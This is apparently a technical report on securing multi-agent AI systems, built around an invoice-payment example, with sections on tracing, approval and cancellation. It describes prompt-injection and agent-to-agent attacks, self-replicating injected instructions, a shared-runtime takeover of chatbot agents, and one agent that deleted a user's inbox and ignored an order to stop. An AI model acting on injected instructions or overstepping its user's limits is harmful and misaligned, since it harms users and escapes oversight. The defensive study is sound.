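| Identity | 98.0–100% / 84.9–87.5% | 78.0–98.0% / 60.0–100% | 78.0–98.0% / 80.6–100% |
| Claimed capabilities | 97.3–99.9% / 80.7–83.3% | 100% / 92.0–100% | 91.3–100% / 86.8–100% |
| Message routing | 96.9–99.8% / 72.5–75.0% | 56.7–66.7% / 92.7–100% | 48.3–66.7% / 100% |
| Message content | 98.1–99.9% / 88.9–91.7% | 89.1–97.3% / 7.1–19.4% | 78.7–100% / 47.5–98.7% |
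| Old or misplaced data | 97.6–99.9% / 87.1–90.0% | 100% / 42.6–100% | 48.0–88.0% / 93.2–95.3% |

Attacks often succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the consequence rate ranged from 7.1% to 100%. Both extremes occurred on ANP with the same model, GLM-5.2. Malicious message content nearly always got through but rarely changed the outcome, while every misrouted message changed it. This is partly because an attack through message content counts as successful once the message is delivered, which is what a protocol is supposed to do.

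Later agents stopped many attacks by checking the facts again, refusing actions that lacked evidence of authorisation, or writing their own scripts to test a reply. They had fewer chances to stop misrouting, because it could send the task to the wrong agent. The average consequence rate also varied by model: 76.1% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.2% with MiniMax-M3 and 87.9% with GLM-5.2.

Liu and colleagues' own figures suggest that false claims about capabilities are the class most in need of protection on ANP and BCS, although they name routing. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all attacks that changed an outcome. On ANP, this share was 92% to 100% for capability claims and 53% to 67% for routing. It was also higher for capability claims on BCS.

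Some of the A2A completion rates don't fit the design the paper describes. Each protocol has 50 identity pairs, so if each pair ran once per model, every rate would be a multiple of 2%, but the paper reports 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.8% for A2A. These may be averages of repeated runs that the paper doesn't mention, so small differences between the protocols deserve little weight. The same model also ran the agents and judged the consequences, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

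#### Finding the responsible agent

After each harmful run, a model tried to identify the agent responsible. Its average Audit-F1 was 29.7% using only the records that each protocol normally produces, and rose to 95.5% with evidence linking each agent's choices and messages to what later agents did with them. On ANP the score rose from 0% to 93.9%, because the ordinary records showed who had logged in and which calls had worked but not which agent had used the answer.

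A company that can't identify the source of the harm may have to disconnect every partner to contain it. The test included only runs in which an attacker had caused harm, so it doesn't show how often the method would identify an innocent agent as the attacker after an ordinary mistake.

#### Checking authority at each hand-off

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its intended use. Conventional code first checks the sender's identity, capabilities and route, and whether the information is still valid. If those checks don't settle whether it does, a language model judges whether the claimed authority fits the task. The guard can then allow the use, limit it, ask for new evidence, or reject the message and look for another verified source. A limit stays attached when the message is forwarded, so a reply that the guard accepts only as information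 can't later authorise a payment.

The researchers tried the guard on the 195 finance pairs with MiniMax-M3:

| Protocol | Attack success | Consequence rate | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 90.9% → 48.2% | 72.2% → 20.1% | 99.4% → 96.4% |
| ANP | 91.3% → 64.3% | 53.5% → 46.5% | 100% → 96.5% |
| BCS | 76.0% → 48.8% | 70.9% → 27.1% | 100% → 92.5% |
| Average | 86.1% → 53.8% | 65.5% → 31.2% | 99.8% → 95.1% |

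Combining the two rates for each kind of attack suggests that the share of attacks that changed an outcome fell from about 58% to 16%. This is a large improvement, but a guard that misses about one attack in six shouldn't be a company's only protection for its payments.

The guard worked best where it could control the decision that determined an attack's outcome. It blocked every routing attack on BCS, which routes messages centrally. On ANP, it blocked only half of the routing attacks, and all the others changed the outcome. Malicious content got through on ANP 92.9% of the time, but limits on how it could be used prevented any consequences.

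Checking capabilities reduced completion the most. On BCS, the guard prevented all consequences of false capability claims, but completion fell to 76.7%. A pair counts as complete only if both versions finish, so this figure doesn't measure how much honest work the guard interrupted. Each kind of attack had only 10 or 15 finance pairs per protocol, so the individual results are much less certain than the averages.

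### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can spread further than a false bank account, which harms one payment, because the instruction can tell the agent to pass it on. Lisichkin's *I'll Just Call You* (August 2026) describes how an attacker could use one AI agent against another in the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit that many developers use to build agents. According to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), the attack could expose credentials and let an outsider tamper with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable automated workflows and fixed the flaws. Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case of such an attack in a production system, but it was a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal attack.

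OpenAI has since found instructions that reproduce themselves. In a disclosure on 25 September 2026, it compared them to a computer worm (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. This happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

How far such an instruction spreads depends on how many new agents each affected agent reaches. If each agent writes to ten others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of passing the instruction on, one affected agent leads to two more on average, and the number of newly affected agents doubles every round. If each agent can write to only four others, the average falls to 0.8 and the spread tends to die out. Limiting which agents can send messages or edit shared files therefore helps even when the models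 are still easy to manipulate.

Files that an agent reads at the start of every session need particular care, because instructions in them remain after a conversation ends. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that harmful text can spread between agents through these files. A one-paragraph warning to the agents almost stopped the spread. Such a warning takes little effort to add, so the company should use one. But it works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent without permission to edit the files can't pass anything on through them.

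### One runtime for many agents

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. In July 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Developers could add Python code to an agent, and Google ran that code. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all agents with such code in one customer's project shared a single environment, with no effective separation between them.

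A file in that environment controlled how every agent's code ran, and any agent's code could overwrite it. Someone with permission to edit one agent could therefore take over the others in the project, read their conversations and send users messages that appeared to come from the chatbot, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attacker could then restore the agent's original code, so the settings page looked normal while the altered file kept running. Google's customer logs recorded neither the change to the file nor the added code.

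The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attacker needed editing rights, which mostly limits the danger to malicious employees and stolen developer accounts. Agents without custom code weren't affected. Neither Varonis nor Google knows of a real attack. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June.

Google and Varonis give customers inconsistent advice. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson says customers don't need to do anything. Varonis says both companies recommend checking past edits for signs of misuse. Customers who used the feature have good reason to check, because the fix doesn't rule out that someone exploited the flaw earlier.

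An administrator could limit a developer's editing rights to a single agent, but the shared environment made this limit ineffective. The flaw did not extend beyond one project, so if the purchasing company used such a platform, it should keep the payment agent in a separate project from agents that more people can edit. It should also ask the provider exactly which resources agents in the same project share.

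### Containing a failure at the payment step

The company can control what happens before money leaves its account, even though it can't prevent every wrong answer or outage. For invoice 2291, it can limit what each message can do, handle missing answers safely and cap the possible loss.

#### Typed results with a stated use

A typed result has named fields with fixed formats, such as a whole number of cents and a three-letter currency code. The host can turn the supplier's reply into this record before passing it on:

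```json
{
  "type": "order_reply",
  "source": "supplier-order-desk",
  "order": "PO-7714",
  "quantity": 40,
  "total_cents": 48000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "allowed_use": "compare_with_purchase_order"
}
```

The host fills in `source` from the authenticated connection and `allowed_use` from the company's own rules, so the supplier can't choose either. The record has no field for free text that could carry an instruction to the payment agent. It also has no field for a bank account, because the order desk has no authority to change one. If the supplier wants to change its account, the request goes to an employee, who calls a number already in the company's records.

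Typed results also make errors easier to find. Kim and colleagues found that structures that included checks on agents' work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers.

#### Timeouts and repeated calls

A timeout is a limit on how long a program waits for an answer. Without one, a slow document server can hold up every purchase waiting for it. The host should set a deadline for the whole job and give each call only part of the remaining time. If the deadline passes without a confirmation, the host should hold the payment, because paying a day late usually costs less than paying the wrong account.

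Repeating a failed call often works, but repeats can multiply. If the host, the gateway and the document firm's server each try up to three times, one request can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the accounting service. When the service is overloaded, these extra calls can prolong the outage. Only one component should repeat the call, and it should wait longer after each attempt, with a little random variation in the pauses. After several failures it should stop calling for a few minutes, a method engineers call a circuit breaker.

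Repeating a payment is riskier, because the first attempt may have gone through before the connection broke. The company's payment server can avoid paying twice by using a fixed payment key:

1. The server creates a key from the supplier's identity and the invoice number, so that every attempt to pay invoice 2291 has the same key.
2. Before it contacts the bank, it saves the key with the status "pending". The database refuses a second entry with the same key, even if two requests arrive at once.
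3. The server sends the payment and the key to the bank.
4. If the bank confirms the payment, the server changes the status to "paid". If no answer arrives in time, it changes the status to "unknown", not "failed".
5. If the host asks again, the server returns the saved status instead of starting another payment.

The server can safely resend an "unknown" payment if the bank recognises repeated keys and ignores duplicates. Otherwise, an employee should check the bank account before the server resends it. The key doesn't prevent a double payment if a supplier sends the same bill under a new invoice number. To prevent that, the payment server has to track how much the company still owes on order PO-7714 and reject any payment above that amount.

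#### Spending limits and separate credentials

A spending limit caps losses even when the company doesn't know what went wrong. If the payment server allows at most €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day, a manipulated agent can lose no more than €20,000 a day. If the company takes three days to notice, the loss could reach €60,000, so the daily limit should reflect how quickly someone reviews payments. A lower limit for accounts the company has never paid reduces the risk further.

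The server has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step. Suppose €16,000 has already gone out today and two requests for €3,000 arrive together. If the server checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the limit, and the total reaches €22,000.

Giving each agent its own narrow token also lets the company revoke a misbehaving agent's token while the other agents keep working. The agents need separate runtimes too, because in a shared environment like Dialogflow's, code from one agent may be able to read another's token.

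The company should decide in advance which parts of the process may continue during an outage. If the supplier's agent is unavailable, an employee can confirm the order by telephone. If the payment server can't reach the database that holds its payment keys and daily totals, it must refuse all payments until the database is back, because it can't distinguish a new payment from a repeated one.

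## Recording who did what across several servers

Spending limits cap a loss but don't show how it happened. Suppose the company paid €480 for 40 units on invoice 2291, and the supplier's records now show that only 35 arrived and the correct total is €420. An auditor wants to know who caused the payment, on what evidence and with whose permission, but no single server has all of this information.

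| Log | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The employee's request, the text the model received, the calls it proposed and any approval | Events inside the servers it called |
| Gateway | The calls that passed through, the login they used and the rules applied | The employee's request and the rest of the model's context |
| Document firm's server | The calls it received and the files it read | What the agent did with the answer |
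| Supplier's agent | The question, the agent's own tool calls and its reply | What the company did next; the company also needs the supplier's help to see any of this log |
| Payment server | The amount, the account and the token | The invoice and the supplier's reply behind the payment |

By default, nobody records the links between these logs, such as which reply led to which payment. Adding such links made the responsible agent much easier to identify in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

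### Following one request across servers

Distributed tracing supplies many of these links. Engineers developed it for ordinary web services, where one click can set off calls to dozens of machines. For the purchasing agent, it works like this:

1. An employee, Ortega, asks the agent to pay invoice 2291. The host generates a random trace identifier for this request.
2. The host opens a span, which is a record of one operation with its start, end and outcome. Every later model call or tool call gets its own span, with the same trace identifier and the identifier of the span that led to it.
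3. When the host calls `read_invoice`, it includes the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in the message.
4. The document firm's server opens a span of its own under the host's span. If it calls the accounting service, it passes the trace identifier on.
5. Each server sends its finished spans to a log store that its operator has chosen.
6. An investigator collects every span with that trace identifier and arranges them as a tree, from Ortega's request down to the payment.

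In MCP, the identifiers go in the `_meta` part of the message:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b2d84f3696ab03e1d75f2c48-5d20c9e7a1b4836f-01"
}
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording this trace. Many tracing systems record only a sample of requests to save money, so the company should record every request that can lead to a payment.

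Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) libraries used this field before the July 2026 version documented it. According to the MCP proposal for the change, if another library used a different name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break between the two. Because the field is in the message body, it also works for local servers, which have no web headers.

Standardizing the name doesn't ensure that anyone records the data. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) built tracing into MCP's official Python SDK, but the SDK records nothing until a developer configures it. Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* describes tracing for Google's own remote servers. That tracing depends on the client passing the identifiers.

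Any server that receives a trace identifier can attach false records to the trace, so the investigator should treat the document firm's spans as the firm's account of events. The host should also record the A2A task identifier for the supplier's agent, since the supplier can search its own logs for that identifier even if it ignores the company's trace identifier.

#### Common names for the fields

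Joined records are easier to search if every server uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for traces and logs, is developing names for AI systems, such as `gen_ai.agent.id` for the agent and `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` for what it sent to a tool. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that the older names for web traffic don't describe model calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is still marked "Development", so names may change, and the company should store the version number with its records.

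These conventions are more useful to a developer looking for a bug than to an auditor. TinyFish observes that they identify which software ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server-management system, proposes sending user and agent identifiers with the trace. Every server further down the chain could then read them, so the company should send the document firm a code that only the company can match to Ortega.

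### What the end of sessions and protocol logging changes

Session IDs were never a reliable way to join records, even before MCP removed sessions in July 2026. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session for as long as they ran. A search for one session ID could therefore find a single call or several unrelated conversations.

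The request numbers in MCP messages can't replace a trace identifier. A number has to be unique only among requests still waiting for a reply, so a host can reuse it later. A repeated call also gets a new number, whereas a trace identifier can cover both attempts.

The deprecation of protocol logging matters more to customers who relied on it for a server's log messages. The July version of Model Context Protocol already forbids a server to send these messages unless the request enables them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, written for Python developers, states that the protocol has no replacement for this feature. A local server should write to its error output, which the host can capture. A remote server should use OpenTelemetry, so the document firm's records go to a log store the firm chooses. The company's contract should therefore require the firm to record the trace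 identifier, keep its logs for an agreed period and hand over the relevant ones in a dispute.

### What to record at each boundary

A trace shows which calls belong together. To answer the auditor's three questions, the records also need the following fields:

| Field | Best recorded by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User and original request | Host | Who started the work, and what they asked for |
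| Agent, model and version | Host | Which software chose the action |
| Tool-definition hash | Host or gateway | Which description of the tool the model had read |
| Token's issuer, audience and scope | Gateway and called server | What the token allowed |
| Arguments | Host and called server | What the agent requested |
| Result | Host and called server | What evidence came back |
| Approval | Host | Who agreed, when, and exactly what the screen showed |

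If two parties each record a call's arguments and result, a difference between their logs can reveal an error or tampering. The company should also record every refusal and the version of the rule behind each decision. The sample audit entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the rule version and links the tool call to the agent's plan and the token used for the call. With entries like this, an investigator could find every call that used a particular token after the plan changed.

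### Reconstructing the disputed payment

Here is a shortened log from the morning of the payment, with only the first four characters of each trace identifier:

```text
trace  time      recorded by     event
7c1e   10:02:11  host            Ortega: "Pay invoice 2291"
7c1e   10:02:14  gateway         read_invoice 2291 -> EUR 480
7c1e   10:02:20  gateway         order desk, PO-7714 -> 40 units, EUR 480
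b93a   10:03:02  host            Lind: "Were any deliveries short?"
b93a   10:03:09  gateway         order desk, PO-7714 -> 35 units, EUR 420
7c1e   10:05:40  host            Ortega approves EUR 480 for invoice 2291
7c1e   10:05:41  payment server  invoice 2291 paid, EUR 480
```

The auditor can find the answer in the five lines marked `7c1e`. Ortega started the payment and approved it, and the invoice and the supplier's reply both gave €480. The supplier corrected the order within the next 49 seconds, but the new figure reached only the agent working for another employee, Lind, and nobody ignored a warning. The company can prevent a repeat by having the host check the order again just before it pays.

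Without the first column, the same log gives a different impression. The purchasing agent seems to have asked about the order twice and received the correction, and Ortega seems to have approved the old amount two and a half minutes later. The host may have its own number for each conversation, but both agents used the same login at the order desk, so the gateway's lines don't show which conversation they belong to. Sorting by time is also risky because clocks on different servers can show different times. If the payment server's clock were five minutes slow, the log would show the payment before Ortega's request for it.

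### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

Real logs can run to hundreds of lines, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labelling took them 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

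GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when shown the whole log at once. It was better at finding the exact step when shown the log one step at a time, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time, against 11.6% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the exact step fell almost to zero.

Part of the difficulty was that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system settings, then measured how much worse a model did when some of that information was removed.

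More recent methods also trace how errors spread. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which later steps used each earlier result, mark suspicious steps and follow their effects. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, an assistant misread it, and a later step reported the wrong total. DeFA correctly traced the error to the misreading rather than the final answer.

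| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best result for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, using GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, using GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row probably overstates how well the method would work on a company's own failures. Who&When Pro consists of successful runs that were made to fail by inserting one error into each (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives reliable labels, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. When GLM-5.2 was simply shown the whole log, it found the right step 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro and 17.9% on the original dataset.

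The answer also depends on how one defines responsibility. Suppose the document firm misreads a total and a checking agent fails to notice. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the misreading is the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the run could still have recovered until that agent missed the error. The company needs to know about both failures, since it may have to repair both components.

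Some failures aren't an agent's fault, so a method that always names an agent as the cause would get them wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs on a benchmark that covers 36 MCP servers because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

An investigator can use these methods to choose where to look first, but they are too unreliable for deciding who should bear a loss. They may be more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, despite making many mistakes on individual runs.

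### Making records hard to alter

An investigation depends on its records, and someone who takes over an agent may try to erase them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. The agent should therefore have no way to edit or delete log entries.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each record gets a hash that depends on its contents and on the previous hash:

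hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes the amount in Ortega's approval, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. The chain can't reveal that a record was false when the host first wrote it.

Signed receipts address part of that problem, depending on who signs them. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a record of each tool call. If the model reports that a search returned five results when the receipt shows three, the software can detect the false report. But an attacker who controls that software can sign false receipts.

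Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, instead proposes that the called service should sign. In this design, called Sello, a payment would produce a receipt as follows:

1. The agent's access token includes a public encryption key that belongs to the company.
2. The payment server carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer.
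3. The server encrypts the receipt with the company's key, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public log.
4. The company finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to the log. The main obstacle is adoption. Figuera acknowledges that no services issue these receipts yet and that they have little reason to start. In the meantime, the company could ask its most important partners to sign their replies and could store the signed copies itself.

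A service may not issue a receipt, and a log's operator could return ten matching receipts and withhold ten more. A dishonest service can also sign a false account of what happened.

Even a genuine receipt proves only what one party sent or says it received. A signed reply would stop the supplier from denying that its order desk had answered "40 units, EUR 480", but it wouldn't show that the figure was correct or that the model relied on it. The host's log can show that the reply was in the model's context before the payment request. The model's own explanation of why it acted is more generated text and may not be accurate.

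Rerunning the agent with one reply changed gives better evidence of what influenced it. Chen and colleagues found that such reruns raised accuracy in identifying the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%. The company would have to use recorded replies and a simulated payment server, because it can't restart the supplier's agent and must not pay the invoice again.

### How much to keep

Complete records help investigators but can also expose sensitive information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a full log may contain personal data, the agent's intermediate reasoning and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. For example, an attacker who can't get into the accounting service may find its invoices in the logs.

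Leaving message content out of the records makes it harder to tell who did what. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 56%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 19%. Yet under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software records message content only if the operator opts in. After a disputed payment, a company that kept the default settings may know when each call happened but not what it contained.

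The company can reduce this conflict by keeping two stores. The first holds trace identifiers, times, hashes, rule decisions and approvals, and the company keeps it for as long as someone could dispute a payment. The second holds the encrypted full text of requests and replies. Few people can open it, each access leaves a record, and the company deletes the text sooner unless there is a dispute. The hash chain covers only the first store, so deleting text from the second doesn't break the chain.

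Someone who obtains a plain hash of a bank account number can recover the number by hashing every likely number until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the company stores the secret key separately, because nobody can calculate the hash without the key.

The host and gateway should remove passwords and access tokens before writing a record to either store, because an attacker who stole the log could otherwise use them to make payments. The Model Context Protocol also forbids credentials and personal information in log messages. To show what permission the agent had, the company needs to record only the token's issuer, audience, scope and expiry time.

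## Keeping approval, interruption and revocation with people

People can use a log to explain the €480 payment afterwards, but they also need ways to prevent or stop such a payment. An employee can approve an action before it happens, interrupt a running job, or withdraw access. A program has to enforce each of these controls, and in the purchasing example that program may run on another company's server.

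Telling an agent to ask before acting does not ensure that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Approving a server or approving an action

An administrator who admits the document firm's server allows agents to use it, whereas an employee who approves invoice 2291 allows a single payment of €480 to one account today. The administrator's approval goes out of date quickly because providers keep changing their servers. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a study by the security firm PromptArmor of 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. In six weeks, 931 of them (37%)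 changed, and providers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. Pinning would hold new tools back for review, but an agent could still delete the wrong file with a tool that passed.

The company should therefore require approval for each action that is hard to undo, such as payments, orders, deletions and messages that send confidential data to a new recipient. The host asks the employee for approval, and the payment server's record of approved invoices prevents another program with a valid token from bypassing this step.

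Each approval should work only once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its one-item limit, but together they can buy two.

An employee can approve a request before the host sends it to the supplier's agent, but the supplier decides whether anyone approves what its agent does next.

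### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks while an agent asked permission to run commands. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

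Anthropic was comparing manual approval with a product feature that it wanted to make the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Employees who handle their company's money may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue alone, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

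In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so careful readers would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, although they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

People seem to overestimate how carefully they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

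Even people who read a request may approve something they never asked for. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. For example, 11 of 34 people accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. In another group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in this group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions.

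A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. It still suggests that standing rules protect people mainly when they make the decision in advance.

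#### Asking fewer questions

More approval prompts can make a system less safe if they wear out the person who answers them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, but does not test real reviewers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that too many requests push people towards broad "remember my approval" settings.

The company can let conventional code decide the clear cases. The payment server could automatically pay an invoice under €200 if it matches a purchase order and the money goes to a known account. It could also refuse every request from an agent to change a supplier's bank account. Employees would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would need thought.

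An automatic reviewer can help with actions that fixed rules don't cover, but Anthropic's missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to defeat it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What the person needs to see

A short approval request can omit the fact that matters most. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, and only the file's history shows the problem.

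The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full event log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
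| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Reviewers in real workplaces may do worse, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, while an employee might see one bad payment in thousands.

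For invoice 2291, the screen might look like this:

```text
PAY INVOICE 2291
Your request   "Pay invoice 2291"
Amount         EUR 480.00
Recipient      account ending 5502, in our records since March 2024
Server         payments.company.example (our own)
Data leaving   account, amount and invoice number, to our bank
Evidence       invoice: EUR 480
               supplier's agent at 10:02: 40 units, EUR 480
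```

The recipient line gives the actual account, because a name such as "the supplier" could hide a change of account. The host's code should fill in each line from the call it is about to send and from the company's records, since a summary by the model could repeat an injected claim. The screen may still display something different from what the model reads. If the amount or account changes after the employee clicks, the approval should no longer be valid. Ortega could have seen from the time beside the supplier's reply that the figure was more than three minutes old.

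### Following a cancel request

Suppose an employee notices a mistake and presses "stop" while the agent is working. The request passes through several programs, and each has less obligation to the company than the one before:

1. *The host* stops running the model and sends no new calls. The company controls this step completely, provided that the button acts on the host's code and doesn't merely send the model a message.
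2. *The tool server* may still be working on an earlier call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the host cancels an ordinary web request by closing the connection on which it expects the reply. The server should then stop, but may carry on if it has already finished or can't cancel the work.
3. *A long-running task* needs a separate `tasks/cancel` message, which the server only has to acknowledge. In MCP's software kit for the C# language, Model Context Protocol passes the message to the tool's code as a signal. The work stops early only if the tool's developer wrote code that responds to it.
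4. *The supplier's agent* receives A2A's cancel request, which doesn't guarantee a stop either. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't say what happens to work that the agent has passed on, so a warehouse company's agent may continue.

A task with the status "cancelled" may still be running. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation for one A2A implementation, says that this status acknowledges the intention to cancel and "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped".

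No protocol can guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, because the server may send a payment to the bank before the cancel message arrives. If the host closes the connection, it can't receive the reply, so it should ask the payment server for the invoice's status afterwards. For long tasks, Model Context Protocol lets the host delete its records as soon as it has sent the cancel message, but the host should keep the task identifier and check how the task ended.

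A network fault can also cancel work by accident, because the server must treat any lost connection as a cancellation. The payment server's developer therefore has to choose a point after which the server finishes the payment even if the connection closes, normally just before it contacts the bank.

#### What happens to steps already taken

Cancelling doesn't undo actions already taken. The company can fully reverse some of them. Others are compensable, meaning a second action can make up for the first.

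| Action | What the company can do afterwards | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Put an invoice on hold | Release it | Reversible |
| Order goods | Cancel the order, perhaps for a fee | Compensable |
| Pay the right supplier too much | Ask for a refund or credit | Compensable |
| Pay a fraudster's account | Ask the bank to recover the money, which may fail | Often irreversible |
| Send confidential data to an outside agent | Ask the recipient to delete it, with no way to check | Irreversible |

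Both payments use the same tool, so a list of dangerous tools can't replace checking the recipient. The company can also make cancellation more useful by putting the payment last in the job and having the payment server wait 30 minutes before contacting the bank. During that time, an employee can withdraw the payment without anyone's help.

### Withdrawing access

If the company no longer trusts the document firm, it can cut the connection in several places.

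| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the server from one host | New calls from that host | Calls from other hosts, and use of stolen tokens |
| Block the server at the gateway | New calls from every agent behind the gateway | Calls that avoid the gateway, and tasks already running |
| Withdraw the company's tokens for the firm's server | Calls by anyone who holds those tokens, once the server learns of the withdrawal | The firm's own access to the accounting service |
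| Withdraw the firm's tokens for the accounting service | New requests by the firm for the company's records, once the service learns of the withdrawal | The firm's use of copies it already has |

A company worried about the firm itself should start with the last row, because the first two steps don't affect the firm's access to the accounting service.

#### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

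Many servers check a token locally by verifying its signature and expiry time. API Evangelist (2026) points out that a valid signature proves who issued the token but does not show whether the issuer has since revoked it. Revoking a token therefore has no effect on such a server until the token expires, although the authorisation server can refuse to issue a new one.

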